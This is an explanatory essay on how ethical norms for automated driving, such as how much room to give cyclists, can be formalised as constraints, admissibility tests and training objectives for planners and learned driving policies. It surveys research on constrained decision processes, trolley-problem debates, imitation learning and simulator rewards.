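# Turning Driving Ethics into Trainable Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles

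## How automated vehicles choose their movements, and where ethics enters

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. The standard scale has five levels of automation. At the lowest two, a human driver watches the road at all times and is responsible for what the car does. From level 3, the system handles the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Level 4 includes robotaxis that carry people around a limited area with nobody at the wheel. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on level 3 and above, because there the software must decide how to act in any situation that arises within its permitted conditions.

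The ethics of automated driving is the study of how automated vehicles should treat their passengers and everyone else on the road. Philosophers, commissions and lawmakers state their answers in words, such as "leave cyclists enough room" or "do not put bystanders at risk." Driving software works with numbers, and engineers train a growing share of it on data instead of writing the rules themselves. They therefore have to turn a norm into something measurable before they can train the software to follow it.

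### From sensors to steering

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules, according to the industry survey *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) supply the raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a box around it and a label such as "cyclist". Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path and the car's speed at each moment along it. For example, the car could stay behind at the cyclist's pace, or pull out, pass and return. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle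 and brakes.

Ethics is easiest to see in planning, where the software weighs a cyclist's space against the passenger's time, but the earlier modules matter too. Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on only an object's bounding box and label, so a cyclist's glance over the shoulder may never reach the planner. Errors also carry over into later modules. If the perception module labels a cyclist as a signpost, the planner will not apply its rules about cyclists.

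In a hand-written planner, an engineer specifies how to find the trajectory. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen such planners from textbook parts. One part finds a path, typically by laying a grid over the road, blocking the cells that lie off the road or too near a standing obstacle, and searching for the path with the lowest total penalty to a point ahead. Another part sets the timing. It generates many candidate movements, discards those that would hit another road user's predicted position, and scores the rest by adding up penalties for discomfort, wrong speed, straying from the path and coming close to others. The planner then chooses the movement with the lowest total. If the car frightens cyclists, an engineer can find the penalty for closeness in the code and raise it.

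A learned policy has no such line to edit. A policy is the rule that maps what the vehicle perceives to what it does next. In a learned system, that rule is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings are adjusted by training. Kapse describes two main training procedures. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output comes close to what human drivers did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning lets the network act by trial and error, usually in simulation, and strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. Either way, the network's treatment of cyclists is spread across all its settings, so an engineer who wants to change it has to change the data, the score or the procedure.

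In 1989, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using input from a camera and a laser range finder. Industry adopted this approach much later; Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, for instance, switched to a network that turns sensor data into driving commands with version 12. Such systems are usually called "end-to-end", a term that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls overloaded. Many of them still contain recognisable parts for perception and prediction, but developers now train those parts together to optimise the final driving behaviour.

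Learned planners do not always drive better than hand-written ones. Look replaced the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end research model, and left its perception unchanged. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than the learned one, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best hand-written planner hit it in 13. But seven of the sixteen did worse than UniAD, and another learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the comparison shows that both kinds are viable but hardly settles which drives better. Developers can also combine them by using hand-written rules to check or correct a learned plan, and those rules might restore a norm lost in training.

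### Rewards, costs and constraints

Reward is the number that training makes as large as possible over time. Kapse's examples are points for progress towards the goal and deductions for collisions. A cost is a number that measures something unwanted, which the software minimises or keeps under a limit. The engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple one for following a path smoothly:

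J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's path and the desired path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the desired path. The formula doesn't account for people, but an engineer could add a term for closeness to a cyclist and would then have to choose its weight.

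A constraint is a condition that the solution must meet however much reward the car would gain by breaking it. Suppose each second of delay costs 1 point and every ten centimetres short of a 1.5-metre passing distance costs 2. Passing at 1.2 metres then costs 6 points, and the car will do it as soon as it saves seven seconds. If the 1.5 metres is a constraint, no saving of time buys the closer pass. (Gros and colleagues use "goal function" as an umbrella term for the losses, objectives and utilities that steer learning or optimisation. The different names matter less than whether a number can be outbid.)

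A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm to that person. The same manoeuvre can therefore be nearly riskless for a passenger and quite risky for a cyclist.

### Outcomes, duties and risks

Philosophers who judge by outcomes hold that the right manoeuvre is the one with the best consequences overall, which in traffic mostly means the least harm. It seems easy to program a car to estimate the harm to each road user and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Gerdes and Thornton raise two problems with this. The car would need far more information than its sensors provide, such as a cyclist's posture or the likely injuries from a particular impact. Minimising total harm can also favour people who take fewer precautions. They cite a case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one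 wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. If every car were programmed this way, wearing a helmet would make a motorcyclist more likely to be hit in such a situation. Furey and Hill (2020) make the same point about seat belts in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*.

In ethics based on duties and rights, some ways of treating a person are wrong even if they lead to a better overall outcome. Gerdes, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), starts from drivers' legal duty of care to every other road user. On this view, if a cyclist swerves into the car's lane, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid the collision without endangering anyone who had no part in it. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likewise argues that a car should not swerve around a person in its path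 unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a looser approach that allows weighing, which a strict duty does not. Everyone on the road has a claim on the vehicle's behaviour, and the vehicle tries to satisfy as many claims as it can, in proportion to their strength. A pedestrian's claim to safety may outweigh a passenger's because the pedestrian would suffer greater harm.

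Norms about risk cover how a car endangers people, even though usually nobody gets hurt. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone programmed them to, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid this. A car that passes a cyclist closely puts the risk on the cyclist. Passing wide moves some of it to oncoming traffic, and sudden braking moves some to the driver behind. Two manoeuvres may carry the same total risk and still differ morally if one puts nearly all of it on a cyclist who gains nothing from the car's quicker trip. People disagree about what a fair share would be and have proposed several rival formulas.

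### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Much of the public discussion has been about rarer cases based on the trolley problem. In this thought experiment from the 1960s, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the automotive version, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either run the person over or hit the wall and kill its passenger. An online survey called the Moral Machine made such cases famous.

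Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that trolley cases are a good guide to the ethics of automated driving. A true trolley case needs a collision that nobody can avoid and a car that can still choose whom to hit, and these conditions tend to conflict. At low speed the car has time to choose, but hitting a wall will probably only injure the passenger, so the harms are no longer alike. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car has little control left. Trolley cases also assume known outcomes, whereas a real car has only probabilities. Finally, they are resolved by one person's moral judgment, although a divided society has to settle the matter politically. Himmelreich calls the conflict between control and unavoidability a worry, since how often it arises depends on engineering facts.

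For learned systems, the strongest objection seems to be the one in Basl and Behrends, *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. Designers of a learned system choose a training regime that shapes behaviour in every situation at once, rather than an answer to one dilemma. Two programmers might both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about the training data. One wants half of it to be unavoidable crashes. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so involve it in more crashes. If the second is right, the regime that saves the most lives may produce a car that, in a very narrow range of cases, veers into five people to spare one. Both programmers could accept that car without giving up their principle.

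Ordinary driving is full of choices that look too small to raise ethical questions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how early to slow for a crosswalk with a poor view. Himmelreich gives two reasons why these choices matter more under automation. First, human drivers make them by feel, but engineers must specify them exactly in software. Copying human drivers is a poor solution, because studies have found that their yielding varies with the pedestrian's age and race. Second, a software release applies the same choice to every car that runs it. One driver who passes cyclists twenty centimetres too close has a limited effect, but if a whole fleet does so over millions of passes, injuries will measurably increase.

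In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends trolley dilemmas as idealisations. No real gas is ideal, but engineers can still use the ideal gas law to relate pressure and temperature. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate which features of an act matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most people would surely say that it may brake instead, so something besides harm must matter, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Keeling argues that such cases are still needed under uncertainty, because somebody must decide what is valuable before a car can maximise expected value.

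Keeling concedes, however, that it is a mistake to feed trolley cases into a crash algorithm as instructions, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. A dilemma such as the helmet case can expose a badly chosen cost term without serving as an example for the network to copy. Keeling's defence of trolley cases seems weaker on risk. A close pass that touches nobody is the most common wrong a car can do to a cyclist, but trolley cases leave it out because their outcomes are known and their victims certain. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers still disagree about how far the comparison with trolley problems helps.

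### A cyclist, a solid line and oncoming traffic

An automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with one lane in each direction. The centre line is solid, which generally forbids crossing it, but the lane is too narrow for the car to pass the cyclist with decent room while staying inside the line. Cars are coming the other way, with gaps between them.

Some rough arithmetic shows how tight this is. Say the cyclist rides at 18 km/h and the car could pass at a steady 50. To get from 15 metres behind the cyclist to 15 metres ahead takes about 3.4 seconds, in which the car covers 47 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 47. The automated car needs almost 95 metres of empty road before it pulls out, with no margin for error, and a good deal more if it has already slowed to the cyclist's pace. It can wait for such a gap and cross the line, squeeze past inside the lane,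 or stay behind. At least four norms bear on the choice:

- Do not endanger the cyclist, who is a vulnerable road user, that is, a person with no vehicle body around them. This covers the distance and speed of a pass, and also how closely the car follows.
- Do not endanger oncoming drivers, who have no part in the car's problem.
- Obey the marking.
- Do not hold up traffic needlessly.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put nearly this case to 18 experts, with a double yellow line but an empty opposite lane. Several said the car should overtake despite the line, because following slowly unsettles the cyclist and frustrates everyone else. Only one, the sole specialist in the law of automated vehicles, explicitly said it should stay behind. The interviewers had asked what the road users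 would do next, so these views on what the car *should* do were unprompted and don't reliably show how many experts held each position. The experts' reasons are more informative. Nearly all put safety first, but they used it to argue both for following and for passing, and they tended to rank obeying the marking below other aims when these conflicted. The meaning of the marking also varies by country. A British expert pointed out that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist who is riding below 10 mph.

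Gerdes's view of when an automated vehicle may break traffic law has become stricter. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a strict rule and traffic law as something to weigh, much as people do when they cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. By 2023, Gerdes told Stanford HAI that an automated vehicle may break the traffic code only to avoid a collision. On the later view, a car stuck behind a cyclist waits if passing would break the law, because it doesn't need to pass to avoid a collision.

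The four norms also differ in how easily they can be specified for a machine. Whether a wheel crossed the line has a yes-or-no answer. Danger comes in degrees and depends on predictions about what other people will do, and "needlessly" can't be measured until someone decides what counts as a need. Which of these norms can an engineer give a learning algorithm as a constraint, rather than as another number to trade off against arriving on time?

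## What it could mean for driving to be ethically admissible

"Ethically admissible" has no established technical definition. In general, it can only mean passing some stated test of moral permissibility, and researchers use similar words for different tests. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, call a driving decision admissible if it is safe and legal. Their software considers four options (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and rules out any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. This test includes no ethical criteria. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, a proposal for building machine-checkable values into AI throughout its development, call an action inadmissible if it breaks a strict moral rule when some alternative breaks none. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to steer a running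 machine to stay within "ethics-respectful" regions.

These tests differ in content, and tests can also differ in what they judge. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) note that researchers in machine ethics traditionally judged one action at a time, and they extend such judgments to whole plans. A test for a car could judge at least four different things.

### Four tests

An action test judges one action at one moment. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe an "acceptable region" AR, which is a set of pairs of a state s and an action a. Action a is admissible in state s if

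(s, a) ∈ AR

Somebody has to choose a default for cases the rules don't mention. Under a permissive default, everything is acceptable unless a rule forbids it. Under a restrictive default, only what the rules explicitly permit or require is acceptable.

A trajectory test judges the next few seconds of driving as a whole, separately for each person. Let rᵢ(T) be the risk that trajectory T imposes on person i, added up over all possible collisions. The trajectory is admissible if

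rᵢ(T) ≤ r_max for every person i

The maximum acceptable risk, r_max, applies to every road user, because a low average can hide a high risk to one cyclist. Somebody has to set this limit too.

A policy test judges the rule that produces the actions, over all the driving it will do. If the car incurs cost cₜ at moment t, policy π is admissible if

J(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the journeys the policy would produce, and d is the limit. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes the corresponding search problem, called a constrained Markov decision process, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected utility among those that keep expected cost within a limit. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep this form but replace the cost limit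 with a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

A process test judges how people developed the car. The process is admissible if it met every condition on an agreed list. For example, the developers might have to consult cyclists, record the passing distance they chose and why, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is safe enough.

### The same cyclist under each test

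The car behind the cyclist on the two-lane road can stay back, squeeze past inside its lane, or wait for a long gap and cross the solid line. Suppose the only rule is never to cross a solid line, and the default is permissive. Then staying back and squeezing past pass the action test, but crossing the line fails. This is odd because squeezing past is the option the cyclist would object to. A restrictive default would rule out squeezing past, unless someone had listed close passes as permitted.

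The trajectory test reverses both verdicts on passing. In an invented example, harm is measured on a scale where death is 1, and each person's risk is limited to 10 millionths. Squeezing past carries a 200-in-a-million chance of clipping the cyclist, with an average harm of 0.3. That is a risk of 60 millionths, so the maneuver is inadmissible. Crossing in a long gap carries a 5-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with the same average harm, and a 2-in-a-million chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.5. The risks are 1.5 millionths for the cyclist and 1 millionth for the oncoming driver, so the maneuver is admissible.

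Suppose the policy test gives one point for every pass closer than 1.5 metres and allows an average of 0.01 points per cyclist. A car that passes one cyclist in 200 this closely averages 0.005 points, so it meets the policy limit even though each close pass fails the trajectory test. The reverse can happen if the policy test instead adds up the risk itself and allows 20 millionths per trip. A car that passes four cyclists per trip at a risk of 9 millionths each keeps every trajectory under the limit of 10 millionths, but its total of 36 millionths breaks the policy limit.

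The result of the process test can differ from the results of all the others. A conscientious team may meet every condition and still release a car that squeezes past because of a fault nobody found, while a careless team that copies recordings of unusually patient drivers may end up with a car that always stays back.

No single test seems able to replace the others. The cyclist is complaining about one pass, so a good average across the fleet doesn't answer the complaint. But a regulator approving a new model can't inspect passes that haven't happened yet, so it has to judge the policy or the process.

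### Dividing policies into moral and immoral

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, worked out a pass-or-fail test for policies in detail. They object to putting ethics into the reward. Small changes to a reward can change behaviour unpredictably, and a single number for travel time and pedestrian safety implies an exchange rate between things that may not have one. Their "ethically compliant autonomous system" keeps the two apart. It has three parts:

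- A decision-making model D describes the task and leaves out ethics. In the paper this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward, and the probability of starting in each state.
- An ethical context E holds the information that moral judgment needs, such as a list of forbidden states.
- A moral principle ρ is a function that takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral".

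The system then solves this problem:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The principle divides all possible policies into moral and immoral ones, and the system picks the moral policy with the highest V(π), even if an immoral policy would score higher.

The loss this causes is the "price of morality", ψ. It is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy overall and the value of the best moral policy:

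ψ = max over s of |V*(s) − V*ρ(s)|

Suppose the reward is minus one per minute, and a ban on crossing solid lines delays the car by two minutes if it is already behind the cyclist, but by only ten seconds on average if it starts from its garage. If no state is worse, ψ is 2. Because ψ depends only on the worst state, it doesn't measure how often the car gets stuck. A system is "realizable" if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle.

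Svegliato and colleagues offer three frameworks and concede that they simplify the theories behind them.

Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong because a deity commands or forbids it. In the framework, a policy is moral if none of its actions has any probability of leading to a forbidden state. The driving version forbids "hazardous" states (driving above the speed limit) and can also forbid "inconsiderate" ones (driving at the limit when there are many pedestrians). The developer, rather than a deity, decides what is forbidden, and the framework has no separate way to express a positive duty. Requiring zero probability is also very demanding. If the forbidden states included hitting a cyclist and the model allowed for sensor errors, probably no policy that drives near cyclists would pass.

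The second framework takes its name from prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties which can conflict. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the framework applies a policy test, which counts a policy as moral if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. The car has a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by crawling along a quiet street, and a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by speeding or by driving at the limit among many pedestrians. Ross thought people have to judge which duty prevails in each particular case, whereas the framework settles this in advance with fixed penalties. Because the tolerance applies to the total, the car can also use it all up in one place, which puts all the permitted risk on the pedestrians there. With the loosest setting, the car drove carefully except on the first road of the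 trip, where it sometimes sped in light pedestrian traffic and drove at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic.

Virtue ethics asks what a virtuous person would do. The framework uses recorded trajectories from a "moral exemplar" and allows an action only if the exemplar took it in the same state. It leaves out character, and also the practical judgment that a virtuous person brings to a new situation. In a state that no exemplar faced, no action passes. (In terms of the action test, the forbidden-state framework has a permissive default and the exemplar framework a restrictive one.)

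The simulations used a small city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. Each road had heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2, and the car could drive at the limit or 10 mph above or below it. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy. Since the reward depends only on time, the figures roughly correspond to extra travel time.

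| Framework and setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states: hazardous only | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states: hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties: tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties: tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties: tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars: cautious, avoiding highways and busy places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

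The unconstrained car drove 10 mph over the limit throughout, so the 15 to 20 percent loss from banning hazardous states comes from not speeding. The longer forbidden list and the cautious exemplars produced exactly the same loss on every trip because both leave the car the same fastest option, which is to drive at the limit on quiet roads and below it among many pedestrians. Two very different moral theories therefore led to the same driving, and the settings mattered more than the choice of theory.

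Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew Markov decision processes but not ethics. The car they programmed could speed in light pedestrian traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average, and could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert programmed these limits twice, once by changing the reward and once by filling in the duties framework. With the framework, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as they allowed. With the reward, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. The framework took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for the reward. The sample was small, and the task suited the framework because "at most once on average" is already in the form of a tolerance. Still, the result supports the modest claim that engineers make fewer mistakes when they can state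 a limit directly.

### Whose interests count

In these simulations, pedestrians appear only as light or heavy traffic. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extend the approach with a "moral community", the set of agents whose welfare counts when the system acts. The developer models the states that each member can be in and how good each state is for that member. The paper adds three principles:

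- The Golden Rule passes a policy if none of its actions lowers any member's expected value by more than a tolerance.
- Act utilitarianism passes a policy if each action brings the members' total expected value within a tolerance of the highest achievable total.
- The veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own position, ignores certain facts, such as which lane a car is in. A policy passes if agents whose situations differ only in those facts do about equally well.

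Nashed and colleagues tested the principles where two lanes merge into one. A car with right of way can let another car in or drive on, and each driver loses one point per time step until they are through. Without a moral principle, the car always drives on. With one, its behavior depended at least as much on the tolerance as on the principle. Under act utilitarianism, it always let others in when the tolerance was below 1.8 and never did at 3.8 or above. Under the Golden Rule, it stopped letting anyone in at 0.48, or about half a time step of delay. With lanes behind the veil, no policy passed below 1.69, and above that the car always drove on. These results exclude policies that choose partly at random.

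A further experiment seems more worrying. Nashed and colleagues replaced the model of how the car's actions affect other drivers with one that contained no information. A policy of always driving on then passed both the Golden Rule and the utilitarian test at every tolerance, including zero. By the same logic, a car could pass these tests while squeezing past cyclists if its developers never modelled how this affects them. The merging experiments include only motorists. Nashed and colleagues warn that a duty to stay in lane may protect motorists but neglect cyclists and construction workers, and they argue that developers need to meet the affected people to find out who and what they have left out. This requirement concerns how the policy is developed, and no formula for the policy can replace it.

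### Lawful, safe, optimal and accepted

Driving can be unlawful and still admissible. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car can usually drive safely and obey the traffic code, but that the two conflict in exceptional cases. If the cyclist falls in front of the car and the only clear space is across the solid line, any plausible moral test would allow the car to steer there, whether or not local law makes an exception.

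Safe driving can be ethically inadmissible. A car could learn from recordings of human drivers to yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race. Even if it never hurt anyone, it would make some people wait longer at the kerb because of their race.

Admissible driving need not be optimal. A car that follows the cyclist for two kilometres and ignores three safe, lawful chances to pass has probably done nothing impermissible, but it has driven badly. Sileno and Zurek model this distinction by treating norms as limits that an action either meets or violates, and values as a way to rank the options within those limits. A strict consequentialist would reject the distinction and say that only the best action is permissible. Sileno and Zurek express this view as an obligation to choose the optimal action, and also describe a weaker version that forbids only actions below a minimum value.

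Ethical admissibility also differs from public acceptance. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed thought human drivers would find it "stupid" for a car to stay behind a cyclist when the opposite lane is empty. Another said automated vehicles should obey the rules at roundabouts even where people routinely ignore them. If the second expert is right, the driving that people accept at those roundabouts is inadmissible, and a car that obeys the rules there will annoy them.

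Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) deliberately bring admissibility and acceptance closer together in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They want a car's decisions to match society's moral expectations, and they use studies of what the public finds acceptable to adjust the strength of each road user's claim. They warn that these adjustments must not become a measure of popularity, but that could be hard to avoid where many drivers resent cyclists.

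### When every option fails

Suppose the cyclist swerves around a pothole just as the car draws level, with a van coming the other way and another car close behind. Every action now breaks a rule or exceeds somebody's risk limit. Sileno and Zurek call an empty set of acceptable actions an unresolved normative conflict. But the car is moving and will do something, so the test can't just reject every action.

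Franziska Poszler, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, told European Scientist that attempts to derive permissible decisions from traditional ethical theories had reached a "dead end". In many traffic situations, she said, every option violated some principle. Poszler's group compares risks instead. This gives a finer assessment, but any firm limit on risk can also leave the car with no acceptable option.

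Another solution is to rank the failures. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) considers machines that distinguish more ethical options from less ethical ones. In the version in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), designers order the ethical principles by gravity, and the machine favours the plan with the fewest and least grave violations. Drechsler and Plump's program compares options principle by principle, starting with the highest priority, and records what it violated. In their example, the program chooses a lie that protects someone's life but still records it as a violation of truthfulness. It also reports when no option is admissible and when two options tie on every principle.

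Evans and colleagues have the car switch to a different procedure when it predicts that every action will end in a collision. In one version, the car must still follow the traffic code and must not endanger anyone uninvolved, for example by driving onto the pavement. It then chooses the remaining action that minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided the harm to each of the others stays below a threshold.

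The best design is probably to return "fail" and let a separate ranking choose the action. The "fail" is still useful because the mistake often came earlier. Here, the car should not have drawn level with the cyclist when a van was coming and there was no room to spare. Svegliato and colleagues criticise "ethical governors", programs that check each action in turn, for considering only the immediate reaction. A test of the whole policy can penalise the approach to the cyclist that left the car without options. It is also useful to learn before release that no policy passes. Nashed and colleagues count this possible result as a benefit of their system because it gives developers a reason to stop and reconsider whether the task suits an autonomous system.

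### Degrees of wrong

If the minimum passing distance is 1.5 metres, passing at 1.45 metres and passing at 30 centimetres both fail, although the second is far worse. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) deals with this problem in a simulated city with traffic rules. One type of agent ignores the rules and looks only for the shortest plan, so it treats equally short plans as equivalent, whatever rules they break. The paper adds penalties for breaking rules so that an agent willing to break them can choose the plan with the smallest total penalty.

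Some philosophers go further and hold that rightness itself comes in degrees. Peterson defends a form of consequentialism on which an act's rightness depends on several separate aspects, such as total wellbeing and how equally people share it. On this view, rightness comes in degrees whenever no act is best in every respect. Crossing the line to give the cyclist room might then be mostly right, because it is best for the cyclist and slightly worse for oncoming drivers. Critics reply that a yes-or-no verdict can take every aspect into account. Two acts can also both be plainly wrong, one more seriously than the other.

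This dispute matters less for a driving test than it may seem, because the test can report both the verdict and the size of the violation. The verdict keeps the limit a constraint, and developers can use the size to fix the 30-centimetre passes first. Dropping the verdict would be worse than dropping the size, because a score alone doesn't show where driving becomes unacceptable.

### Whether ethical terms apply to vehicles

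Svegliato and colleagues hold that many autonomous systems must be "explicit ethical agents", capable of some form of moral reasoning. Evans and colleagues disagree, arguing that a computer only manipulates symbols whose meaning comes from programmers and users. A system trained on images labelled "cat", for example, has no knowledge of real cats. They also argue that values such as dignity are not computable, and that people's moral deliberation draws on history, lifelong education and an understanding of context that no set of parameters captures. On this view, machines make no ethical decisions, although what they do can matter ethically to people. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly says that a vehicle may appear to make an ethical choice without recognising that it faced one. Responsibility therefore stays with the people and organisations that develop and use the vehicle.

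"Admissible" can still apply to a car's driving, as a judgment on what its designers built and released. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, yet people can rightly call the result discriminatory and require its makers to change it. The objection is therefore a reason not to call a car an ethical agent, but it doesn't undermine any of the four tests.

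Evans and colleagues seem less convincing when they argue that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, so that claims compete mainly in unavoidable collisions and risky manoeuvres. Ordinary driving already distributes risk, as Krügel and Uhl argue. Evans and colleagues' proposed reward formula reflects this, since it includes a weighted penalty for closeness to each road user in normal traffic.

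The reply that the test judges designers applies most simply to a hand-written planner, because an engineer chose the penalty for closeness. With a learned policy, perhaps nobody chose to have the car pass cyclists at eighty centimetres, but the developers did choose the training data, the score and how much testing to do before release, so judging them has to start with those choices.

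## What learned driving systems are trained to optimise

Developers of driving systems published in 2025 and 2026 mostly train their networks to copy recorded drivers, collect reward in a simulator, or drive in ways that score or rank well. They often train the same network on several of these objectives in turn. The objectives help determine how much room a car gives a cyclist, though few developers would describe them as ethical.

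### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes its data as pairs of a situation s and the action a that an expert driver took there. Training then minimises the average gap between the network's action and the expert's. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, measure the gap in throttle and steering as a squared error:

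L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π_θ is the policy with settings θ, and N is the number of recorded moments.

Suppose a similar loss compares the network's position on the road with a recorded driver's, and the driver passed a cyclist at 1.2 metres. Passing at 1.0 metres and passing at 1.4 metres produce the same error, although only the first leaves the cyclist less room than the driver did. If the driver passed at 0.8 metres, only a pass at 0.8 metres has zero error. If the driver was doing ten over the limit, a network that matches that speed scores better than one that keeps to the limit. The unstated norm is to drive as the recorded drivers did. Developers can remove recordings of bad driving, but they then have to define bad driving, which imitation seemed to make unnecessary.

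Training on squared error also averages different drivers' choices. If half the drivers wait behind the cyclist and half pull out fully, the single answer with the lowest error is a car halfway out of its lane, which none of them did. Some newer systems generate a trajectory instead of predicting this average. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, has one network that generates a short explanation of the driving decision and another that produces the movement. The first network learns to give high probability to the words of a reference explanation. The second uses flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. On the road, it starts from noise and follows the predicted directions. Different noise can lead to waiting or to passing, which largely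 removes the averaging problem. But the target is still the recorded action, so a fleet trained only this way would presumably squeeze past cyclists about as often as the recorded drivers did.

Ordinary training can also leave out rules almost entirely. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested planners in scenarios where a traffic sign determines the right behaviour, and the standard planners complied in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of them. One planner reached 72.3 percent after training aimed at the rules, compared with 80.0 percent for the best expert program, which had privileged information. A planner can learn most of these rules when its training includes them, so the standard planners' failure seems to come from their training.

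### Rewards in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward instead of collecting recordings. A common version for driving is self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving road users and learn from meeting one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple this way in a simulator called GigaFlow. It covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data, and afterwards averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The reward adds up nine terms, of which four matter most here:

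- Reaching a waypoint or the final goal earns 1.
- A collision costs α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α lies between 0 and 3.
- Leaving the road costs between 0 and 3.
- Crossing a stop line at a red light costs between 0 and 1.

Smaller terms cover comfort, forward motion, reversing, time and position in the lane. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each simulated driver, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. For the long safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision weight to 3 and the red-light weight to 1. At those settings, the penalty for hitting someone at 50 km/h is about 4.4, slightly more than the reward for reaching four waypoints. The penalty for running a red light equals the reward for reaching one waypoint. The collision formula is the same for a pedestrian and a lorry.

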